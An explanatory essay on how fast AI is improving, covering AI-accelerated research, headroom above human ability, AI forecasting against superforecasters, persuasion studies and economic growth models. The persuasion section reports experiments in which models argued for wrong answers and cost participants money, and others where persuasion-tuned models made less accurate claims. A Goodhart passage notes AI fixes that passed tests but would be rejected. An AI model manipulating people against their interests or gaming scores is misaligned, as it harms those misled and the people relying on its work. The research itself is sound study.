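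The figure of 80% is less certain than the acceleration itself. Tadepalli points out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from what it uses to train the finished models. By his formula, doubling the speed of research would take about 3.5 times as much labour if nothing else changed, but only twice as much if computing power for research also doubled. After allowing for such purchases, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

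Another estimate of AI's contribution is higher. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that the rest of their work had not sped up. By a standard economic formula, each researcher is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. With no additional computing power, Tadepalli's formula translates this into research about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's 1.9. But Kwa's calculation counts a line of AI's code as worth as much as a line of a person's, so the true figure is lower if AI writes long-winded code.

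A second sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits trend lines to the losses of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The logarithmic pattern would predict no such acceleration if computing power grew steadily and methods stayed the same.

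AI may not have caused the bend. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining and solved the problem in early 2026. The company could then use two years of ordinary human research all at once, and it had plenty of spare computing power to apply it to. If so, the bend would reflect a burst of catching up, and the loss would soon go back to falling slowly.

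Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test used only a small amount of text. A few more models should help settle the matter, since catching up can't go on for long.

Even when loss really improves, it is hard to tell how much ability has improved. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. So GPT-4o and o3 could have similar losses but very different abilities.

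The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss improved sharply but broad indexes of ability showed no matching jump. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem, though the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as only a hypothesis. If so, two models that predict text equally well could score very differently once both have time to reason.

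### Can progress speed up while returns fall?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model of self-improvement to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith (2026) summarises their argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

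This is compatible with METR's result. Suppose a company makes twice as much progress this year as last year, on four times the research budget. METR measures something like the yearly progress, which doubled, while Garicano and Imas are interested in the progress per dollar, which halved. A company can continue like this for as long as its investors will fund the growing budget.

Their finding also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress slows only if β is greater than λ. Past spending is an uncertain guide to the future because most of it paid for human researchers and chips. If AI can do the researchers' work for much less, the price of each gain might stop rising until chips become the main limit.

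The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, goes further and puts a number on the shortfall. On current data, he thinks, the process by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He gives several reasons:

- AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
- Each increase in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.
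- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power.
- There was no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote, in September 2026.

Later evidence counts against the last of these. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data, which both appeared within two months, show progress speeding up, though not a runaway process. Naam's first point has held up better. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". His estimate of 5 to 10 comes from a period when people still did that work, so it could change quickly if AI learned to do it. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and asks for better data.

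The evidence for an explosion also has a gap. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of speed doesn't show that it will, because effort jumps when AI first joins a research team, and that speeds up progress whatever the value of β. With λ at 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 50% faster. If β is 0.8 and nothing else changes, progress will be back to its old speed once the software is about two-thirds more efficient.

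To tell whether the acceleration compounds, researchers would need to measure whether the growth rate keeps rising as the software improves, preferably with computing power held constant. Nobody has published such data. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest theories about bottlenecks. A shortage could still occur later, when far more automated researchers need computing power for experiments.

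His position seems about right. The evidence as of late 2026 makes it hard to argue that the increasing resources needed for each gain have slowed progress to a crawl, or soon will. We still don't know whether λ is greater than β, and the table shows that a difference of 0.3 in β can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### Faster progress at what?

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's sense, which requires a machine to excel in practically every field. Models became superb at mathematics once they could practise on thousands of problems with answers that a computer could check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the same to happen with AI research, because a computer can also check whether a new training method lowers the loss.

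*The Goodhart Singularity* argues that automated AI research may not yield ability in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An automated laboratory would need scores to compare its models. It might improve those scores extremely quickly while abilities that are hard to score, such as tact or political judgement, improved slowly or not at all.

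There is some evidence of this already. A well-known programming test has AI agents fix faults in real software. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain that software would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration of 2024 in four measures of ability and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training their models for such conditions.

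On the other hand, ability often spreads beyond what developers measure. A model can learn something about tact from novels and letters during pretraining, without anyone writing a scoring system for it. Lorica observes that improvements in pretraining loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and computer security. The gains from AI could be broad if it mainly speeds up pretraining, but they are more likely to be uneven if it mainly speeds up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. We can't tell from OpenAI's loss data which is happening, because the company measured the loss on its own code and published nothing comparable for medical notes or diplomatic history.

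Uneven gains could also slow the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. AI research involves choosing which of a hundred plausible ideas deserves a month of scarce computing time, and it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. A model can't practise making such choices thousands of times, so it may improve at writing the code for an experiment much faster than at deciding whether to run it.

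## How far can a machine outperform the best people?

No machine, however intelligent, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game always ends in a draw when neither player makes a mistake. Chess has far more headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Stockfish beats every grandmaster, and newer versions of it keep beating older ones. If most important tasks have as little headroom as noughts and crosses, superintelligence would add little to what the best people can already do.

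### Which tasks leave room for improvement?

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes several kinds of task that leave machines little room to outperform people. People already solve Rubik's cubes very reliably, so a machine can't be much more reliable. Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they could ever be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Other tasks are too hard for anyone, including machines. For example, AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

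Grace expects machines to have more room to outperform people at tasks where people use clumsy methods. Most people can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic by a huge margin. There is also plenty of room in tasks where thinking takes up most of the time and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall, though she considers the question open.

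Others expect a smaller advantage. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022) that AI's advantage should be largest on short-term tasks and smallest in long-range strategy, where the world is too unpredictable for more calculation to help much. They noted that chief executives and political leaders tend to be cleverer than average but not exceptionally so. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* (2023), the commentator Richard Hanania listed steeply diminishing returns to intelligence as one reason predictions of catastrophe might be wrong.

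François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, said in March 2026 that increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. Once a ball is nearly round, nobody can make it much rounder. He does expect machines to have other advantages over people, such as speed and memory.

His comparison works only if people are already nearly round, and people have misjudged how much room they have to improve before. Some professional Go players used to think the best of them were within a few stones of perfect play. Around the start of 2017, a version of AlphaGo won sixty online games in a row against top professionals. Go suits machines unusually well, since its rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself. But it shows that the best people in a field can be far from the limit without knowing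 it.

### When does a small gain in ability matter?

Even where there is headroom, equal gains in ability can bring very unequal gains in success. Chess players measure ability with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The table shows a program that keeps improving against an opponent that stays the same. The last column ignores draws, so the expected score equals the chance of a win.

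| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Gain from the last 200 points | Chance of winning ten games in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 73% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 91% |

The last 200 points would be worth little to someone who wanted to win a single game, but they might be worth a lot to someone who needed ten wins in a row.

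Many real jobs are more like the winning streak, because one mistake can ruin them. In a task with 100 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%, even though a test of single steps would barely show the improvement.

The calculation exaggerates the value of ability if people can catch mistakes. A worker who is right 99% of the time, and who catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, ends up right 99.9% of the time. Checking can therefore substitute for greater ability, which is partly how organisations of fallible people build safe aircraft.

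Opponents usually improve too. Grace points out that a small advantage in a contest can always be worth having, but nobody is better off if everyone acquires it. She imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, and trials coming out much as before. A company might pay a great deal for a slightly better trading program even if competition between such programs does little for anyone else.

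Both examples also keep the task fixed, but greater ability can make it possible to do tasks that nobody could do before. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. A machine that reaches level 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it can solve problems that no person can. The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 may be an example, depending on how the dispute over credit turns out.

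A test of problems that people can solve would not distinguish the level 10 machine from a very good mathematician, because both would score 100%. Scores levelling off on an old test are therefore weak evidence that ability has stopped mattering. But the problems that only a machine can solve may not be valuable. There are countless chess positions that only a computer can solve, and few people need the answers.

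### Does power come from intelligence or from tools?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is misleading to compare a machine with an unaided person. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they observe that people today are biologically almost the same as people who lived before technology, yet can change the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. They regard AI as one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI would be the more intelligent of the two.

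Grace makes a similar point with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob, an average twenty-first-century American, can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from everything other people have discovered and built, and from banks, shops and telephones that let millions of strangers cooperate. Intelligence doesn't seem to give people much power even over their neighbours, since geniuses today live much like everybody else.

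A machine somewhat cleverer than any person therefore shouldn't suddenly have somewhat better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though it recruited John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century.

This is a good argument against expecting too much of a single machine, but a weaker one against expecting too much of a large number of them. Bob's tools exist because people thought of them, as Grace acknowledges, and an AI company could run enough copies of a model to match the workforce of the Manhattan Project many times over. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But they might not be allowed as much power as people. A person's power depends on having a job, an income, legal rights and people who listen, and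 society could refuse all of these to a machine.

Comparing AI with people who use AI can't show how much headroom there is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. The team is then exactly as good as the program, so AI can't beat people who use AI, however good it becomes. The comparison may still be relevant to control, because the person can refuse to make the move.

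Narayanan and Kapoor's more substantial claim is that few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform the best people. They think people are limited mainly by speed, and that most work doesn't require superhuman speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. Grace adds that having a skill yourself, rather than relying on a tool, matters most for small, quick jobs. Someone who can multiply large numbers in her head may shop more easily than someone who needs a calculator, but both can work out whether to buy a house.

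In 2025 they also turned the claim into a testable prediction. They wrote that people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. AI would therefore not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

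### Why can't a better forecaster remove every error?

The prediction relies on irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecaster would make with the information available. For example, no forecaster can expect to call more than 50% of fair coin flips correctly.

Forecasting researchers often measure error with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*. Averaging the two gives

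expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by getting the probability right, but cannot change the first. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, while a perfect forecast of 70% would score 0.21 on average. Even someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25.

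Even a difference of 0.01 can be worth a lot to a gambler. If a betting market prices the candidate's chances at 60%, someone who knows the true figure is 70% can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 70 cents on average, a return of about 17%. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relayed one company founder's account of an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money.

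The phrase "given the information available" also matters, because better information can lower the floor. Suppose the 70% is an average over two situations. In two-thirds of such elections the candidate has quietly won over a key region and has a 95% chance, and in the other third the chance is only 20%. A forecaster who finds out which situation applies has an expected score of about 0.085, far below the floor of 0.21 for one who knows only the average. Reading the region's newspapers might reveal which situation applies, but thinking longer about the national polls would not.

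ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with people, provides some evidence of this effect. Many of its questions come from betting and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the site's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared those older probabilities with the ones on the due date. The average Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077, so ten days of news removed about 9% of the error.

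Chaos puts a tighter limit on some forecasts. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, then measuring today's weather a thousand times as accurately delays the trouble by about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That buys about 20 more days of useful forecasts. A further thousandfold improvement buys another 20.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this would limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, no matter how good the measurements were. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments would gain even less than one with better instruments.

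But chaos limits prediction much more than it limits control. A ship's captain can't predict next Thursday's waves but can cross an ocean by correcting the course every hour. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore most convincing for plans that people must settle far in advance. A machine that noticed changes sooner and responded faster could do well in a chaotic world without predicting far ahead.

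### Have machines overtaken the best forecasters?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts, and found that they did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters, and they are the obvious people to compare a machine with.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a benchmark the institute runs. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting sites and often require judgement about one-off events. The best AI system, made by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and slightly ahead of them on the questions from forecasting sites. It searches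 for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on an index where 100 means perfect foresight and 50 means calling everything a toss-up. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. He calls the superforecasters' score "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience".

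The highest achievable score on ForecastBench may be well below 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster with perfect judgement would score only 54 on questions whose true probability is 70%. Nobody knows the true probabilities of ForecastBench's questions, so nobody can say how close 69 is to the limit.

It is also uncertain whether the machines have caught up with the superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute statistically compares them with AI systems that answered different questions later. It admits that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

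Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas in practice they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically mentions teams. The company's other evidence is weaker. It reports that superforecasters were 100% certain of an American interest rate cut in September 2025, when the market put the chance in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score on that one question was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

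Another objection is that the AI systems may mostly copy the probabilities that ForecastBench shows them. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse on the site-based questions than those probabilities, and none did demonstrably better after allowing for the number of entrants. Some of ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the probabilities but only 51.5 without them, hardly better than giving every question a probability of 50%. The superforecasters had seen the probabilities too, and they and Cassi's system came closest to improving on them.

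The fairest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where a team of the best bots and ten professional forecasters regularly answer the same new questions. The scores below are the bot team's average points per question relative to the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, being one point behind means giving about 1% less probability to what happened, for instance 50.5% instead of 51%.

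| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the teams had in effect tied, since the latest gap was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals still look better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot, but they held six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine a season earlier.

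Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a bot won the summer contest, the first time this had happened, although Metaculus users in July had put the chance at only 15%. Winning a contest with so few questions takes luck as well as skill. The bot that came third in spring was fortieth when Astral Codex Ten checked partway through the summer.

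### Does parity mean that forecasting has no headroom?

These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because bots have drawn level with the best people without meaningfully outperforming them. Bots have not had a lead close to the 20 points that professionals had in 2025 in any live contest. But the results are a weak test of the prediction. AI would have to draw level with the best people before passing them by a wide margin, so both sides should have expected a tie in 2026.

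Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes changing his mind, partly through working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He now thinks that people often use intuition because proper research would take too long. In half an hour, he writes, an AI can do research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

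If he is right, the machines' advantage is in finding information, the only thing that can lower the floor in the Brier calculation. Irreducible error would then be a weaker barrier than Narayanan and Kapoor think. But better search tools alone don't seem to be enough. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different ways of searching the web, and the differences between their scores were small enough to be noise.

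Machines may already have more room to outperform people at forecasting company profits than at forecasting elections. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared predictions by an AI from Samaya with Wall Street's estimates of quarterly earnings, and the AI won 40 times out of 50. If the two were evenly matched and the 50 cases were independent, the AI would win at least 40 about once in 84,000 tries. The cases may not have been independent, because companies' profits rise and fall together. Analysts' estimates also tend to be a little low, since companies like to announce that they have beaten them, so an AI could win often just by predicting slightly higher profits. Counting wins also doesn't show how much more accurate the AI was.

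The best human forecasters now use AI, so a tie between them and bots could mean that human judgement still adds something, or that both sides are relying on much the same analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people "simple automated tools", but it would be hard to defend if those tools included the systems people were competing against. Future contests would be more informative if they included a group of professionals working without language models.

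Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but calls this prediction a great test. If AI reaches the level of the best forecasters and then stops improving, he would take more seriously the idea that people are near the limit in other fields too. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The answer could depend on the kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, when researchers tested them about a year earlier. Both people and machines have been poor at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Events given a 5%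 chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Errors that repeat in the same direction can be reduced, so there must be some room to improve on these forecasts.

Researchers could measure headroom directly in an artificial world. Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to test AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Freeciv is easier than real politics but, unlike politics, it can be replayed. Researchers can restart a game from the same point many times, changing one decision if they like, and see how often each outcome occurs. They could then calculate the irreducible part of the Brier score and how close the best forecasters come to it.

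Even if AI never gets much better than the best people at forecasting, it will be far cheaper. In a test on Alexander's blog, an AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that a project to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. A human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

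### Can AI talk people into acting against their interests?

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their prediction about persuasion to getting people to act against their own interests. They complain that many experiments measure something easier. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any manipulation.

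AI can already beat ordinary people at persuasion, which is an easier standard than beating the best. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people had short online debates, each against another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

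*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the prediction. Participants took a quiz and earned a bonus for accuracy. As they chose their answers, they chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who would be paid for persuading them. Both the model and the human persuaders sometimes argued for a wrong answer. The model succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than the humans overall, and about 10 points more often when arguing for a wrong answer. Participants whom it misled earned less money.

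This counts against the prediction to some extent, because the model outperformed people at getting others to do something that cost them money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, while Narayanan and Kapoor were talking about trained people. The sums were also small, and the people being persuaded didn't realise that they were acting against their interests. Convincing someone of a false answer is easier than convincing them to hand over their savings, though a swindler may only need to convince someone of something false to get their savings.

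Experiments on political persuasion have found real but limited effects. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. But feeling warmer towards a candidate may not change how people vote, and most of these voters would presumably have heard counterarguments before polling day.

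Making models larger seems to add little to their persuasiveness. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Turn Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested political messages written by 24 models of different sizes on about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether the messages were coherent and on topic, and the best models' messages already nearly always were.

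*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and giving them better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

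The first generation of chatbots had not reached the limit of persuasion, and untried methods may achieve more. Any large gain might be temporary, though. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general, but also describes a possible world with little, in which people soon become better at resisting better advertisements. The experiments can't test this, since most involve a single conversation with somebody who has never met such a persuader before.

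A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would compare a model with experienced salespeople or negotiators over several weeks, with enough money at stake to make people careful. Researchers could ethically do this with modest sums they provided, but not with anyone's life savings, so the first evidence about large sacrifices will probably come from fraud investigators.

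## What limits the economic value of greater intelligence?

Suppose a firm's staff spend five days designing each kitchen and five days fitting it. If AI makes the design instant, they can finish a kitchen every five days instead of every ten, so output doubles. A more intelligent AI couldn't raise output further, because fitting a kitchen would still take five days. If nine of the ten days' work became instant, output could rise at most tenfold.

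The step that stays slow is a bottleneck. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. The table gives some results.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That work is 10 times as fast | That work is 100 times as fast | That work is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

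In the kitchen business, a program that designs ten times as fast as people brings most of the possible gain from faster design, and a far better program adds almost nothing. The better program is worth much more in a process with hardly any slow steps, such as proving theorems. A clever enough machine might also shorten the slow step, which for kitchens is installation. If it designed kitchens that people could snap together in a day, output would rise tenfold.

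### Economies with weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. They also assume that tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, just as a bakery with only one oven can't make unlimited bread from unlimited flour.

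When machines make a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on everything else, a pattern the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Farming, for example, has become far more productive, but its share of the economy has shrunk. Growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Computers calculate about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of physics leave little room for further improvement.

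Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a similar comparison by Charles Jones, who co-authored that model. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

Growth can stay steady even as machines take over nearly all tasks. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, but growth settles at a constant rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few things they do are scarce and essential.

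Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth in output that additional workers and equipment don't explain. The estimate is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to work out when machines took over each task.

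They then calculate the effect of AI doing some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. If σ is 0.3, a 10% fall in a task's relative price leads firms to use about 3% more of it relative to other tasks.

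Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. They take cognitive work to be half of all paid labour and a third of GDP. Infinite cognitive work would then raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ were 0.3.

In their forecasts, automation spreads and speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated, and growth will reach 2.5% a year by 2075. The forecasts for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

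The growth forecast is much higher if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Incomes can't actually become infinite, but the result shows how much growth depends on automating the last essential tasks.

### Explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines what would happen if machines could do nearly all the work. It defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

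An economy can use its savings to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do everything workers do, the economy could build workers too, and their output would pay for more AI workers. Some would do research, and a single good idea can make every other worker more productive. Doubling the workers and machines would then more than double output, so growth would accelerate.

Ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only a little over 60%, before counting any gains from new ideas.

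Growth could also exceed 30% without any new ideas if the hardware to replace one worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved at least a fifth of its income. The $15,000 figure is based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times that much, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices, although chips have been getting cheaper.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a simulation based on similar reasoning. Investment buys computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the simulation can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. When they added obstacles that might slow growth, such as workers who can't change jobs and investors who doubt that full automation is possible, growth still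 reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

But the standard settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Under the same settings, the recommended investment in AI for 2025 alone is $25 trillion, about 50 times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. The world may be investing far too little, or investors may see obstacles that the simulation leaves out, in which case its growth figures are also too high.

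### Why do the forecasts differ so much?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. But Erdil and Besiroglu also include weak links in their calculations, and they find that output could rise 100-fold even if people still had to do 10% of tasks, whereas the kitchen calculation allows only a tenfold rise.

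Part of the difference comes from what happens to people whose work machines take over. These people are idle in Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite automation, but not in the pair's long-run forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu assume displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, as if the kitchen designers all learned to fit kitchens. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each assumption when AI makes 90% of tasks free.

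| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,150 |

The kitchen calculation assumes that everyone moves and that σ is zero, which means no amount of design can replace any fitting. But free design might save some fitting, for example by producing parts that never need trimming. Small differences in σ then have a large effect on the result. Epoch AI's simulation uses a value of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's.

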